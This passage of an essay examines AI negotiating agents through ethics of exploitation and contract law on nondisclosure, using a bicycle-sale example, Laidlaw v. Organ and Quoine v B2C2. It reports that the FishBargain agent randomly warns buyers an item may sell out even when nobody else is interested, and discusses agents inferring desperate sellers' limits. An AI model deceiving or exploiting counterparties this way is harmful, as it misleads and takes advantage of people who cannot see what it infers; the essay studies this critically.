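Outside the laboratory, people sometimes out-negotiate the AI. Journalists at the Wall Street Journal talked an AI agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). This was a newsroom stunt, and few shoppers would put as much effort into a single purchase, but it shows that an AI seller can be a very weak negotiator.

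Businesses that use negotiating agents publish more encouraging results, but these mostly cover their own side. Digital Watch's *AI chatbots begin to bargain on our behalf* reports that Walmart's software started with smaller suppliers in Canada, now works in several countries and has closed most of its negotiations. A high closing rate does not show whether the suppliers got better or worse terms than a human buyer would have given them. Customer satisfaction is also a poor guide to the terms. Fortune reported in 2024 that shoppers using the haggling chatbot Nibble were more inclined to buy expensive items because they felt they were getting a deal, even if the discount was small.

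*FishBargain* describes an agent that bargains with human buyers on the second-hand marketplace Xianyu and aims to sell at the highest possible price. The agent tracks every offer the buyer makes, including indirect ones such as "How about a 20% discount?", and tries to predict the buyer's next move before it answers. It then picks a persuasive technique at random from a list. One technique is to create urgency by warning that the item may sell out soon. Because the choice is random, a buyer could receive this warning even if nobody else is interested.

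Thousands of individual sellers have tried the agent. In the published evaluation, the full system closed 69% of negotiations and a basic version closed 55%, with GPT-4o judging whether a deal had occurred and at what price. The average price rose from 5% of the way between the seller's minimum and the list price with the basic version to 15% with the full system, which is still close to the minimum. The evaluation cannot show how buyers fared, because it did not measure what they were willing to pay or whether they knew they were talking to an AI.

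A randomised trial on the same platform may provide better evidence. Deng (2026), in *AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, registered a plan for 100 buyers to contact 2,000 real sellers. The buyer works alone in a quarter of the contacts, and writes the messages using information from an AI in another quarter. In the remaining half, the AI supplies the information and writes the messages, and the buyer edits the messages in half of those contacts. The trial measures whether the sellers lower their price and by how much.

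The bargaining was due to finish in April 2026, but the registration, last updated in February, lists the trial as ongoing and contains no results. The results should show whether AI help gets bigger discounts from real sellers, but not why, because the registered outcomes do not include the lowest price each seller would have accepted. A bigger discount could mean that the AI had worked out the seller's limit or that it had just asked for more.

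## Is it wrong to use what the other side does not know it revealed?

An AI agent could estimate the seller's minimum and buy the bicycle for $205. Whether that would be wrong is a separate question from how often it could happen. The seller agreed to the price, nobody lied to her, and she is $5 better off than if she had kept the bicycle.

The case against the deal rests on three claims. The first is that the man got much more from the sale than he otherwise would have. The second is that he got it because his agent had worked out the woman's minimum, a weakness she could not see. The third is that taking advantage of such a weakness is unfair, even when both sides gain. If all three are true, the deal was exploitation in the moral sense.

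### More than what?

The claim that the man got more than he otherwise would have needs a standard of comparison. One standard is an even split, which would price the bicycle at $250. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) explains why few current theories rely on equal shares, using the example of a hiker lost in the desert who pays $1,000 for a bottle of water. If she values her life at $1 million, she gets 99.9% of the surplus and the water seller gets 0.1%, so by the standard of equal shares she is exploiting him.

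An even split also takes both sides' limits as given. Suppose that without the move, the woman would have accepted no less than $260. The midpoint between her limit and the man's $300 would then have been $280, so a price of $250 already lets him profit from her deadline. The Encyclopedia makes a similar point about a traveller who has to sell her phone after a burglary. With more time she could get as much as $1,000, but she needs money now and would take $100 from the only buyer around, who would pay up to $200. An even split gives a price of $150, which seems unfair because only the burglary made it so low.

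The philosopher Alan Wertheimer instead defined a fair price as what something would fetch in a competitive market where neither side has an information advantage or is under undue pressure. If bicycles like hers sell for about $250, $205 is about $45 too low. If they sell for $205, the man has not exploited her, even though he gains $95 and she gains $5. His gain is larger because he likes the bicycle more than most people do. Wertheimer claimed only that neither side takes special advantage of the other's situation at the market price, not that this price is just in every respect.

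John Locke drew a similar line. A merchant may charge more for corn in Dunkirk during a near-famine than in Ostend, because the higher price is the market price in Dunkirk. But if anchors usually sell for £100, a seller may not charge the captain of a ship in distress £5,000 because the captain has no choice. Everyone in Dunkirk faces the same shortage, while the price of the anchor depends on one man's trouble. An AI agent that bases its offer on one person's limit is doing what the anchor seller did, usually with much less at stake.

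The Encyclopedia objects that Wertheimer's conditions rule out too much. Professors earn a living from knowing things their students don't. Someone who has left her lunch at home will pay more than usual for a sandwich, and it doesn't seem unfair to sell her one. The legal scholar Anthony Kronman defends profiting from information one has worked to acquire (see the next section), which is another reason to doubt that every information advantage is unfair. Wertheimer's standard can also be hard to apply to used goods. If similar bicycles have recently sold for anything from $180 to $290, nobody can say that $205 is $45 too low.

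The man may also have gained nothing from the knowledge, since Miceli-Barone and colleagues' informed agents did badly. An agent that learns the woman's minimum and still pays her more than $250 has not taken advantage of her, even if it tried to.

### Which weaknesses count?

The seller knows that she has to move on Friday and that nobody else has made an offer, but she does not know that the buyer knows this too. Her ignorance matters because she could have looked for a second bidder if she had known. Knowing what the store has learned would not help a shopper who can only accept or refuse a posted price, so if that price is unfair, it must be for some other reason.

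One such reason is the weakness itself, but philosophers disagree about which weaknesses make a deal exploitative. Ruth Sample and Jeremy Snyder focus on basic needs. They hold that we should help people who lack food, shelter or medical care, and that it is wrong to treat their need as an opportunity for profit. Hillel Steiner holds that exploitation requires an earlier injustice. On his view, the man exploits the woman by using her deadline if her landlord evicted her illegally, but not if she is moving because she found a nicer flat.

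Robert Goodin thinks people have a duty to protect the vulnerable, however they became vulnerable. Matt Zwolinski also rejects the need for an earlier injustice. He argues that it would be exploitative to demand everything a stranded traveller owns in return for a rescue, even if she got stranded through her own poor planning. A deal can also follow an injustice without being exploitative. A contractor who charges the normal price to rebuild a house after arson profits from a crime but doesn't exploit the owner. These examples are hard to reconcile with Steiner's account, which traces exploitation to an earlier injustice.

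But Benjamin Ferguson points out that if others always have to go easy on people in a weak position, however they got there, people have less reason to avoid getting into one. If buyers had to disregard deadlines, sellers could leave everything until the last week and let buyers bear the cost. Serena Olsaretti's work suggests a compromise in which the other side may profit, up to a point, from a weakness that someone brought on herself. The woman might then have no complaint about getting $230 because she started late, but still have a complaint about getting $205.

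### Can a deal be wrong if both sides gain?

The man had no duty to buy the bicycle. If he had never written to the seller, she would have been $5 worse off and nobody would have blamed him. So how can it be worse to buy it and leave her $5 better off?

This is the reasoning behind the non-worseness claim, which Zwolinski has used to defend several unpopular kinds of deal. The claim is that dealing with someone cannot be worse than not dealing with her if one has a right not to deal, both sides gain, both consent, and nobody else suffers. In *The Ethics of Price Gouging*, Zwolinski (2008) argues that sharply raising the price of necessities after a disaster can be permissible and need not reflect badly on the seller's character, and that laws against it are not morally justified.

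One reply to the non-worseness claim is that a deal should be compared with a fair deal rather than with no deal. An employer with no duty to hire anyone might pay men $30 an hour and women $15 for the same work, and the women might accept because their other options are worse. Everyone gains and consents, but most people would say she wrongs the women, although she would have wronged nobody by hiring no one. If that is right, a person can be free to refuse a deal without being free to make it on any terms. A defender of the claim could insist that paying women $15 is still no worse than not hiring them, but few people would find that easy to accept.

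One can also accept the claim and draw the opposite lesson, that if exploiting someone in desperate need is no better than ignoring her, perhaps ignoring her is worse than we thought. This reply is stronger for necessities than for second-hand bicycles, because the man may certainly ignore an advertisement for a bicycle, but it is less clear that a passer-by may ignore the stranded traveller. That could be how Zwolinski can condemn the extortionate rescue and still defend the claim, which covers only deals that one is free to refuse.

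Faraci (2019), in *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim*, separates whether a deal is wrong from whether anyone should stop it. In his example, an employer pays a full-time worker too little to cover food and shelter, although she could pay more and still make a profit. The job is nevertheless the worker's best option. Faraci argues that it is reasonable to believe both that the employer wrongs the worker and that outsiders should leave the arrangement alone, because ending it would hurt him. Similarly, someone could think the man behaved badly and still not want the platform to cancel the sale.

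The Encyclopedia notes that a person may know enough to refuse any deal that leaves her worse off, but not know that a fairer deal is available. This reason to intervene fits the bicycle seller better than the hiker. The seller might have got $250 if she had understood her situation, while the hiker already understands hers and would gain nothing from an explanation.

The usual economic defence of price gouging is also weaker here. High prices for generators after a storm encourage people to bring in more generators. In *Efficiency, Equity, and Price Gouging* (2009), a reply to Zwolinski, Snyder accepts that efficiency matters but argues that high prices undercut fair access to essential goods. The $205 offer does not make bicycles easier to get, because only one seller sees it. It can save a worthwhile sale, but in the earlier calculation most of the informed buyer's extra gain came at the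 seller's expense.

Wood (1995), in *Exploitation*, suggests a complaint that does not depend on the price being too low. For Wood, exploiting someone means using her by taking advantage of a vulnerability. This is not unjust by definition, but we consider it shameful to do and degrading to suffer. The woman might be angry to learn that software had searched her messages for signs of desperation, even if other buyers were also paying about $205.

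### What the public calls unfair

In *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking*, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1986) surveyed randomly selected residents of Toronto and Vancouver by telephone in 1984 and 1985 about several ways of profiting from someone else's weak position. Respondents heard a short scenario and rated what the firm, landlord or employer did.

| Scenario | Unfair | Respondents |
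|---|---|---|
| A landlord learns that a tenant has taken a job nearby and is unlikely to move, so he raises the rent by $40 a month more than planned | 91% | 157 |
| A shop raises the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a snowstorm | 82% | 107 |
| A grocery chain charges 5% more in the one town where it has no competitor | 76% | 101 |
| A shop auctions its last popular doll the week before Christmas | 74% | 101 |
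| An employer asks four qualified candidates for the lowest salary they would accept and hires the cheapest | 64% | 154 |
| A landlord raises the rent to cover higher costs, although the tenant will have to move | 25% | 151 |

Most respondents accepted a rent increase when a landlord's costs had gone up, even though it would force a tenant on a fixed income out of her home. Almost nobody accepted an increase based on what a landlord had learned about the tenant. Kahneman and colleagues explain such answers with a principle they call dual entitlement, under which customers are entitled to the usual price and firms to their usual profit. A firm may therefore pass on higher costs, but it may not increase its profit by charging customers more than usual.

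The landlord who learns about the new job resembles an AI agent that discovers an exposed position, because he found out why the tenant was unlikely to leave and charged accordingly. But the question did not specify whether the tenant knew he had found out, so the answers show that people dislike this use of the information, not whether secrecy makes it worse. The job candidates knew they were revealing their limits, since the employer asked for them openly, and 64% of respondents still objected.

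There are also reasons to think respondents would judge the bicycle sale less harshly. Kahneman and colleagues found that people hold a landlord to stricter rules when renewing a tenant's lease than when renting to a new tenant, and the man and woman had never dealt with each other before. People also accept that owners of houses and paintings will sell for as much as they can get. Kahneman and colleagues think this is because buyers can resell them, as they can bicycles. Judgments also depend on who profits. When the interviewers added that the money from the doll auction would go to UNICEF, the share who called it unfair fell from 74% to 21%.

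Kahneman and colleagues report these judgments without claiming that they are right. They also suggest that people get used to prices they once considered unfair. If most shops began setting a separate price for each customer, the 91% might fall even if the practice were no fairer.

Disapproval can restrain a firm, but only if customers find out what the firm did. In the same surveys, 68% of respondents said they would switch to a pharmacy five minutes further away if the nearer one had raised its prices while its competitor was temporarily closed. The bicycle seller cannot punish the man this way, because she does not know that he did anything she might object to.

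### Agreeing to the price and agreeing to be read

The woman consented to sell for $205, but not to the agent estimating her minimum. However, people do not normally need permission to draw conclusions from what others tell them, and a human buyer who heard about Friday would also have realised that she was in a hurry. An agent would need her permission to go into her email account, but not to read the messages she sent to its principal. If there is a problem with her consent, it is that she agreed to the price without knowing how the agent had arrived at it.

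A common defence is that the counterparty accepted this risk by entering a negotiation. Albert Carr's *Is Business Bluffing Ethical?* (1968) compares business to poker and argues that normal business practice often breaks the rules of ordinary morality, that most business people accept this, and that anyone who refuses to do the same is at a serious disadvantage. In *The Poker Analogy (Carr)*, Lee (2006) summarises the argument as the claim that bluffing is permissible in business because it is permissible in poker and running a business is like playing poker. Lee then asks what makes bluffing acceptable in poker and whether business has the same feature.

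Consent is one plausible answer. Everyone at a poker table knows that the others may bluff and chose to sit down anyway. *The Moral Poker Face* argues that everyday life usually lacks this shared knowledge. *On the Analogy Between Business and Sport* (Sinnicks, 2022) objects to the analogy on related grounds, because a harm someone chose to risk differs from one she did not. The woman who needs to get rid of a bicycle before Friday is not in business, and may not think of herself as playing a game.

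Suppose she does know how haggling works and expects the man to pretend that he can't go above $210. She has then accepted that buyers bluff about their own limits, but not necessarily that a buyer can see hers. Bluffing makes sense in poker because the players cannot see each other's cards. A player who secretly sees everyone's cards is no longer playing the game that the others agreed to.

But poker players do read each other. They watch for shaking hands and hesitation, and nobody calls it cheating. The agent's inference from the woman's Friday deadline and quick replies looks more like this than like a mirror behind her chair. This is the best argument for extending the poker defence to AI agents. Its weakness is that poker players know which signals they might be giving away and can practise hiding them. The woman probably knows that a deadline makes her look eager, but she may not realise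 that anyone could learn something from how fast she types.

A real dispute over cards shows how hard it can be to say when using such information is wrong. Phil Ivey, a famous poker player, won almost $10 million at baccarat from the Borgata casino in Atlantic City by recognising valuable cards from small irregularities in the pattern on their backs. Much like the bicycle seller, the casino did not know it was giving this information away. Nanci Carr (2021) sides with Ivey, arguing that casinos design their games to give themselves an advantage, so players should be free to use one too. This defence relies on the casino's own advantage, which the bicycle seller does not have.

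What players accept also depends on unwritten rules. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Honour Among Thieves* describes a poker hand in which one player had already called another's bet. The players understood that deception should stop at that point, even if the casino's rules allowed it. Buyers and sellers in second-hand markets have no settled understanding about AI agents yet. Some sellers assume a buyer may be using one, and others have never thought about it.

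In *Shrewd Bargaining on the Moral Frontier*, Dees and Cramton (1991) argue that moral obligations depend on trust that others will follow the same rules, and are weaker where there is no basis for that trust. This could excuse a buyer whose supplier is also using an agent to estimate the buyer's limit. It is a weaker excuse for the man with the bicycle, since nothing suggests that the woman was doing the same to him. In *Deception and Mutual Trust*, their later reply to the philosopher Alan Strudler, they add that deception in negotiation is regrettable even when it concerns only a reservation price, except in a few recreational settings.

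Strudler (2023), in *Lying about Reservation Prices in Business Negotiation*, agrees that consent cannot justify lying about one's limit, but argues that assumption of risk can, because people who negotiate in a fair setting knowingly take the risk that the other side will lie about its limit. Critics doubt that people take this risk willingly. Even if they do, the defence does not cover an unaware counterparty, because nobody can knowingly take a risk that has never occurred to her. But Strudler is defending lies, and the man's agent told none, so the failure of this defence does not prove that the agent did anything that needed defending.

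The philosopher Joseph Heath makes a more economic version of the game argument. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Morality, Competition, and the Firm*, Heath thinks competition suspends the golden rule. A petrol station owner who is about to lower his prices should not have to ask how he would feel if the station across the street did the same. But Heath does not think every competitive tactic is acceptable. *Moving Beyond Market Failure* lists taking advantage of information asymmetries among the kinds of behaviour he considers a cause of market failure.

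If such behaviour is wrong only when it causes market failure, the verdict depends on how the information affects the market. In Acquisti and Varian's example, tracking was wasteful because the unaware customers lost more than the shop gained. Knowing the bicycle seller's minimum, however, makes it easier to reach a deal. Under Heath's approach, the shop might therefore have acted wrongly and the bicycle buyer might not have, even though both profit from someone else's ignorance.

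### Would she take it back?

One could instead say that the woman's consent fails if she would withdraw it on learning the facts. This test is appealing because it depends only on what she would say about the sale if somebody explained it to her, so nobody has to decide what the rules of bargaining are.

Taken literally, the test invalidates most negotiated sales. If the woman learned that the man would have paid $300, she would want to reopen the negotiation even if he had used no AI and knew nothing about her. Almost everyone who haggles would want the same on learning the other side's limit, but under any ordinary view of consent they have no right to reopen the deal.

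The test works better if it covers only facts about how the other side arrived at its offer. Suppose the woman learns that the $205 came from an estimate of her minimum, but still does not know what the man would pay. If she would then have asked for more or looked for another buyer, her consent fails. If a human buyer had guessed from her messages that she was in a hurry, she would probably have expected that, and her consent stands. This version of the test accounts for much of the discomfort about AI agents. It also does not depend on the market price, since she could object to the method even if most buyers would have paid $205.

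However, the answer still depends on her alternatives. Suppose two sellers receive the same offer from the same agent. One has a neighbour who might pay $240, and would withdraw if she learned about the estimate. The other has no other buyer and would sell anyway. The agent treated them identically, but only the first seller's consent fails the test. The test therefore gives the least protection to people who have no other option, such as the hiker, who knows why the water costs $1,000 and would buy it again.

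### Four cases

The theories disagree most clearly when the same kind of advantage appears in different situations.

In the first case, a dealer at a flea market sees a customer's face light up when she notices a lamp. He asks for $80, although similar lamps sell for $60, and she pays.

In another case, the bicycle seller means to tell her sister "I'd let it go for 200" but sends the message to the buyer by mistake. The buyer's agent reads it and offers $205. Similar bicycles sell for $250.

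A third seller needs money tonight for her son's operation. She does not mention it, but she asks how fast the buyer's bank transfers money and wants to meet outside a hospital. The buyer's agent works out what is happening. Her car would normally sell for $9,000, but the agent offers $5,100, just above her minimum of $5,000.

Finally, a man with little money has his agent negotiate with a large phone company, which charges him $45 a month. Rival companies charge about $30 for the same service. The agent infers from the company chatbot's replies that the chatbot can go down to $30, and gets the plan for $31.

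| Does the standard count against the deal? | Lamp | Misdirected message | Operation | Phone company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive price (Wertheimer) | Yes, by $20 | Yes, by $45 | Yes, by $3,900 | No |
| Basic needs (Sample, Snyder) | No | No | Yes, if she is left without enough to live on | No |
| Earlier injustice (Steiner) | No | No | Only if an injustice put her in this position | No |
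| Non-worseness claim | No | No | No, if the buyer is free to walk away | No |
| Retrospective consent, limited to how the offer came about | No | Yes | No, if she has no other buyer | Possibly |

The competitive price gives the most intuitive ranking, since the operation comes out as by far the worst case. It also implies that the flea market dealer did something wrong, though hardly anyone would condemn the dealer. Its defenders can reply that $20 is a small wrong, or that the customer was under no pressure and could have walked to the next stall.

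The basic needs theory offers less protection than it seems to. If the $5,100 pays for the operation and leaves the woman enough for food and rent, the buyer has arguably met the theory's standard, even though he got the car for $3,900 less than it was worth. He more directly violates Goodin's duty to protect the vulnerable. Under Steiner's theory, the buyer is not at fault if the boy is simply ill, but he is if, say, an insurer has wrongly refused to pay for the boy's treatment. It is hard to believe that whether the buyer acted wrongly depends on what an insurer did.

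The retrospective consent test gives the worst results. It protects the woman who sent a message to the wrong person, which seems reasonable. But it does not protect the mother, who would still have to sell tonight if someone explained the agent's reasoning to her. It could also protect the phone company from its poor customer, because the company might well have held out for $40 if it had known that the agent could read its chatbot.

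The misdirected message is also difficult because the seller revealed her limit herself, and the agent did nothing to obtain it. Card players disagree about whether a player may take advantage of seeing a card that an opponent showed by accident, and negotiators could reasonably disagree about this too. But the agent knew, without having to infer it, that she had not meant the buyer to see the message, and it could easily have told her about the mistake. The buyer should not use her mistake if he objects to people using his own in this way.

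Using what the phone company revealed is the easiest case to defend. The company chose to negotiate through software, it can study thousands of its own conversations, and the customer ends up paying roughly what its rivals charge. As with Ivey and the casino, the weaker side is using an advantage against a party that set the rules in its own favour. The customer's poverty adds little to this argument. A rich customer who paid $31 would be paying a price just as close to the competitive one, and being poor would not entitle the man to buy the mother's car for $5,100. A later section discusses what an agent should do when a good deal for its principal is a bad one for somebody else.

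### Does it matter that a machine did it, or how often?

If the man had worked out the woman's minimum himself, she would have received the same $205. None of the theories in the table treats a machine's inference differently from a person's, but people know less about what machines can infer. Everyone learns as a child that facial expressions can reveal what a person is thinking, but few people know that the delay before they refuse an offer can too. A defence based on accepted risk is therefore weaker for the AI agent today, and will become stronger as people learn what agents can infer. That knowledge would not help the mother, however, just as it does not help the hiker.

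Two people who haggle face to face can also read each other. The lamp dealer sees his customer's excitement, and she may notice that he has had no other customers all morning. If an AI agent sells the lamp instead, she sees only its messages, and it can delay or word them to give away nothing. This loss of reciprocity matters on Dees and Cramton's view because it undermines the claim that both sides are playing by the same rules.

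An agent that takes an extra $45 from each of 10,000 sellers takes $450,000 in total, although no seller loses more than $45. Someone who thinks each deal is fair has no obvious reason to object to the total. But some philosophers think a whole system can be exploitative, as well as individual deals. Maeve McKeown, for example, calls a system exploitative if it limits the options of disadvantaged groups in ways that benefit more powerful ones. If the best agents mostly work for large firms and their counterparties are mostly individuals without an agent, many small advantages could add up to exploitation in that sense.

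Using a machine also makes it harder to say who is to blame. Ferguson argues that someone who gains unfairly exploits the other side only if he believes, or is in a position where he ought to believe, that he is wronging them. The buyer of the $9,000 car never saw the messages about the hospital and may know only that his agent got the car for $5,100. It is unclear whether the agent has beliefs in the relevant sense. On Ferguson's account, the sale could then be unfair without the buyer having exploited anyone.

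But the account also covers negligence, and a price that far below the market should make a buyer wonder why the seller accepted it. A buyer who pays $205 for a bicycle has less reason to wonder. A company has much less excuse than either buyer if it builds an agent to look for signs of desperation, knowing that some of the people the agent finds will be paying for surgery.

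## When does the law require a negotiator to speak?

If the bicycle seller found out how the agent had arrived at $205 and asked a court to undo the sale, she would probably lose. In common-law countries such as England and the United States, a negotiator is usually allowed to use knowledge that the other side lacks without disclosing it. The main limit is that he may not mislead the other side.

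### The news from Ghent

The best-known American authority is the U.S. Supreme Court's 1817 decision in *Laidlaw v. Organ*. In February 1815, Hector Organ was bargaining in New Orleans with Francis Girault of Peter Laidlaw & Co. for 111 hogsheads (large barrels) of tobacco. Overnight, three men brought word from the British fleet that Britain and the United States had signed a peace treaty at Ghent. Organ heard the news from the brother of one of these men, and the brother had a one-third share in the profits of the purchase. Organ called on Girault soon after sunrise.

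Girault had not heard the news. He asked Organ whether there was any news that might raise the price, then sold him the tobacco for $7,544.69. There was no evidence that Organ had said anything false. The news became public that morning, and the tobacco rose in value by 30% to 50%, or roughly $2,300 to $3,800. The firm took the tobacco back by force, and Organ sued.

Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that Organ did not have to share the news. He thought a duty to share it would be hard to limit when both sides could get the same information. But each party also had to avoid saying or doing anything "tending to impose upon the other". The trial judge had told the jury to find for Organ, so the Supreme Court ordered a new trial at which a jury would decide whether Organ had misled Girault. Marshall did not settle whether silence after a direct question was deceptive. The firm's lawyer had argued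 that such silence was as deceptive as a false answer, and Organ's lawyer had replied that it could just as easily have meant yes.

The bicycle buyer's agent therefore does not have to disclose its estimate of the woman's minimum price. If she asked whether the buyer was using AI to work it out, a false "no" would be a misrepresentation, while changing the subject would put her in Girault's position. But Marshall's reasoning fits her less well, because Girault could have heard the same news an hour earlier, while she has no way to see the agent's estimate.

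### When silence counts as a false statement

The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Contracts § 161* (1981), part of an influential summary of American contract law, gives four situations in which staying silent about a fact counts as asserting that the fact does not exist. A negotiator must speak if an earlier statement of his would otherwise mislead, if he knows that the other side misunderstands what a written contract says or does, or if the two have a relationship of trust. He must also speak if he knows that the other side is mistaken about a basic assumption behind the contract and silence would fall short of good faith and reasonable standards of fair dealing.

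The exception for basic assumptions is the most open-ended, and the Restatement's illustrations show that it can depend on how the buyer learned the fact. A buyer who discovers from government surveys that land contains valuable minerals can keep quiet, but one who found out by trespassing cannot. The agent's conduct is closer to reading a survey, because it read messages the woman had sent to its principal rather than getting into her email account. She would also have to show that the buyer's ignorance of her minimum was a basic assumption of the sale, and a court could well treat the chance that the buyer would learn it as an ordinary risk of haggling.

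According to Wonnell's *The Structure of a General Theory of Nondisclosure* (1991), courts have often distinguished between silent buyers and silent sellers, and between facts about the goods themselves and outside facts such as market news. Both distinctions weaken the position of a seller who hides a cracked frame and strengthen that of a buyer who keeps quiet about what he has learned of the seller's deadline.

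### Good faith in France

Civil-law systems, which rest on comprehensive codes, generally expect more openness from negotiators than English law does. *Culpable Silence* (1998) quotes the legal scholar Fabre-Magnan, who describes English law as "traditionally hostile" to duties of disclosure.

The official report of *Laidlaw* reprints a discussion by the French jurist Robert-Joseph Pothier of an old example from Cicero. A merchant brings corn to Rhodes during a shortage, knowing that many more ships are close behind. Pothier doubted that the merchant could in good conscience charge 100 livres for corn he knew would be worth 20 two days later, but he accepted that no court would listen to the buyers' complaint.

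French law has since made more of this enforceable. Since 2016, the Civil Code has required negotiators to act in good faith and to share information they know is decisive for the other side's consent, if the other side is legitimately unaware of it or trusts them to disclose it. However, the information must relate directly to the content of the contract or the status of the parties, and nobody has to reveal an estimate of what the goods are worth. In 2000, France's highest civil court had already let a buyer keep photographs by Édouard Baldus that he had bought for 1,000 francs each, although he knew they were worth far more and the seller did not. If a buyer can keep quiet about what the goods are worth, a French court is unlikely to make him reveal what he has worked out about the lowest price the seller would accept.

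### Should the law reward the effort?

*Mistake, Disclosure, Information, and the Law of Contracts* (Kronman, 1978) gives an economic reason for letting some people keep quiet. Suppose an oil company pays for a survey and finds signs of oil under a farm. If it had to tell the farmer before buying, he would charge for the oil, the company could not recover the cost of the survey, and companies would stop looking. Someone who overhears the same fact on a train spent nothing to learn it, so making him disclose it would not discourage research. Kronman would therefore let people withhold information they gained through deliberate effort, but not information they came across by chance.

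Organ's tip is hard to classify because he heard it from an acquaintance, but merchants also cultivate such acquaintances on purpose. Judged on effort alone, the bicycle agent's estimate would qualify for protection, but the $200 figure in the message the seller meant for her sister would not.

But effort spent getting information can be wasteful. As the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1971, information can make money for the person who has it and still be worth nothing to society. The survey leads to oil that might otherwise have stayed in the ground, but news of the peace was going to reach all of New Orleans within hours, so learning it at sunrise mainly moved money from one merchant to another.

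Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, builds this distinction into a model of sales. In the model, people spend too much on acquiring information if disclosure is voluntary. Shavell concludes that the law should require sellers to disclose, but that buyers may need to be allowed to stay silent, because otherwise they might not look for information that makes what is sold more valuable. However, Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, show that mandatory disclosure by sellers no longer gives the best result when owners start out knowing more about their property than buyers do.

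*Mistake in Contract* combines this distinction with Kronman's. People who deliberately acquire information can keep it to themselves if it is productive, but should have to disclose it if it only redistributes wealth. There is no economic reason to protect information of either kind that someone acquired by chance.

Knowing another person's limit mostly shifts money from one party to the other. Suppose the man pays $10 for an agent whose estimate of the woman's limit lowers the price of the bicycle from $250 to $205. He gains $35 after paying for the agent, she loses $45, and together they are $10 worse off. Such an estimate can also save a sale that would otherwise fail, but in the earlier calculation saved sales accounted for only about a quarter of the buyer's extra gain.

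A duty to disclose would have to take an unusual form here. The farmer does not know about the oil, but the woman already knows she would take $200, so the agent would have to tell her that it had worked this out.

*Rational Bargaining Theory and Contract* (Barnett 1992) defends the rule in *Laidlaw* and argues that profiting from some kinds of undisclosed information is not fraud. However, Barnett's broader theory of contract gives the bicycle seller an argument. It holds that people who say nothing about a legal default rule have consented to it if they could easily have learned about it and agreed on something else. If they could not, courts should choose a rule that fits the common expectations of the parties' community. Girault was a merchant and did ask about news, but the seller could hardly have negotiated over an inference that had never occurred to her. The right rule for her therefore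 depends on what people on second-hand platforms expect of each other, which is still unsettled for AI agents.

### Offers that are obviously wrong

A negotiator who knows that the other side has misstated its offer cannot hold them to it. In *Hartog v. Colin and Shields*, a 1939 English case, the sellers of Argentine hare skins quoted a price per pound when they meant per skin. There were about three skins to a pound, so the buyer would have paid about a third of the intended price. The earlier negotiations had used prices per skin, as was customary in the trade. The judge found that the buyer "could not reasonably have supposed" that the offer expressed the sellers' real intention, and the buyer lost.

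Lawyers call this snapping up an offer. The rule would protect the bicycle seller if she typed $25 instead of $250 and the buyer accepted, knowing it was a typo. It does not help her with the $205, because she meant to sell at that price.

The mistake must concern a term of the contract, and courts have applied this requirement strictly, as the review of earlier cases in the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) shows. In *Smith v Hughes* (1871), a racehorse trainer bought new oats from a farmer, believing they were old. The contract would have bound the trainer even if the farmer had realised his mistake. He could escape it only if the farmer had believed that the trainer thought the contract itself promised old oats.

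*Statoil v Louis Dreyfus*, an English case from 2008, is closer to the bicycle sale. One company settled a claim for shipping delays after its employee miscalculated the claim, thinking the ship had finished unloading on 13 October instead of the 24th. The other side's negotiator noticed the mistake and said nothing. The settlement was still binding because the date was a reason for agreeing to it, not one of its terms. The bicycle seller's belief that the buyer could not see her limit is also only a reason for agreeing to the sale.

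### What lawyers have to do

If the buyer's lawyer had received the message meant for the seller's sister, she would have had to tell the seller, but private buyers and their software have no equivalent duty. Rule 4.4(b) of the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, on which most states base their own rules, requires a lawyer to notify the sender promptly if she receives a document relating to a client's case and knows, or reasonably should know, that it was sent by mistake. Other law determines whether she must also return the document or disregard its contents. Notice alone would give the seller a chance to look for another bidder before answering.

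The Model Rules allow more bluffing. Rule 4.1 forbids lawyers to make false statements of material fact to others. But comment 2 explains that under the conventions of negotiation, people do not ordinarily take statements about a party's valuation or the settlement it would accept as statements of material fact. A lawyer could therefore say that the man would not go above $210 when he would in fact pay $300.

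She could not falsely claim that a similar bicycle was available for $190. Contract law can impose much the same limit on people who are not lawyers. In *Kabatchnick v. Hanover-Elm* (1952), the highest court in Massachusetts let a tenant sue a landlord who had obtained a higher rent by inventing a rival offer.

### Trading programs at 250 times the market price

In *Quoine*, two programs made the contracts with nobody watching. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, and its own program made about 98% of the trades that kept the market liquid. On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update this program, which lost access to outside prices and stopped placing new orders to trade ether for bitcoin. By 19 April, few orders were left. Because the market was thin, the exchange's software treated two customers who had borrowed ether as unable to repay it and started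 buying ether for them at the best price available.

Soon the best price available came from B2C2, a trading firm. Its programmer, Maxime Boonen, had included a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether, about 250 times the usual rate of 0.04, for times when there were too few orders to calculate a normal price. In 13 trades, B2C2 received about 3,093 bitcoin for 309 ether, which would normally have fetched about 12 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

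Four of the five judges held that the trades were binding. In their view, the customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would operate, not about a term of their contracts, so they were in a similar position to the company that got the unloading date wrong. To determine what B2C2 had known, the majority looked at the mind of its programmer, Boonen, because the program was deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output. They asked whether he had known, or should have known, that only somebody acting under a mistake would accept the fallback price, and whether he had meant to take advantage of that.

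The majority accepted the trial judge's finding that the programmer had neither known nor intended this. He had chosen the price mainly to keep the program running and to protect the firm if something unexpected happened. But in the majority's view, somebody who learned of a mistake after writing the code and left the program running to profit from it would also count as knowing.

The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, thought this approach ignored an obvious error. Any human trader who saw the prices would have recognised it, and Boonen did so the next morning, when he emailed Quoine under the heading "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". Mance would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought, and would have let Quoine undo the trades because no third party stood to lose. He wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords".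 The majority considered his test artificial because both sides had chosen to trade without human review.

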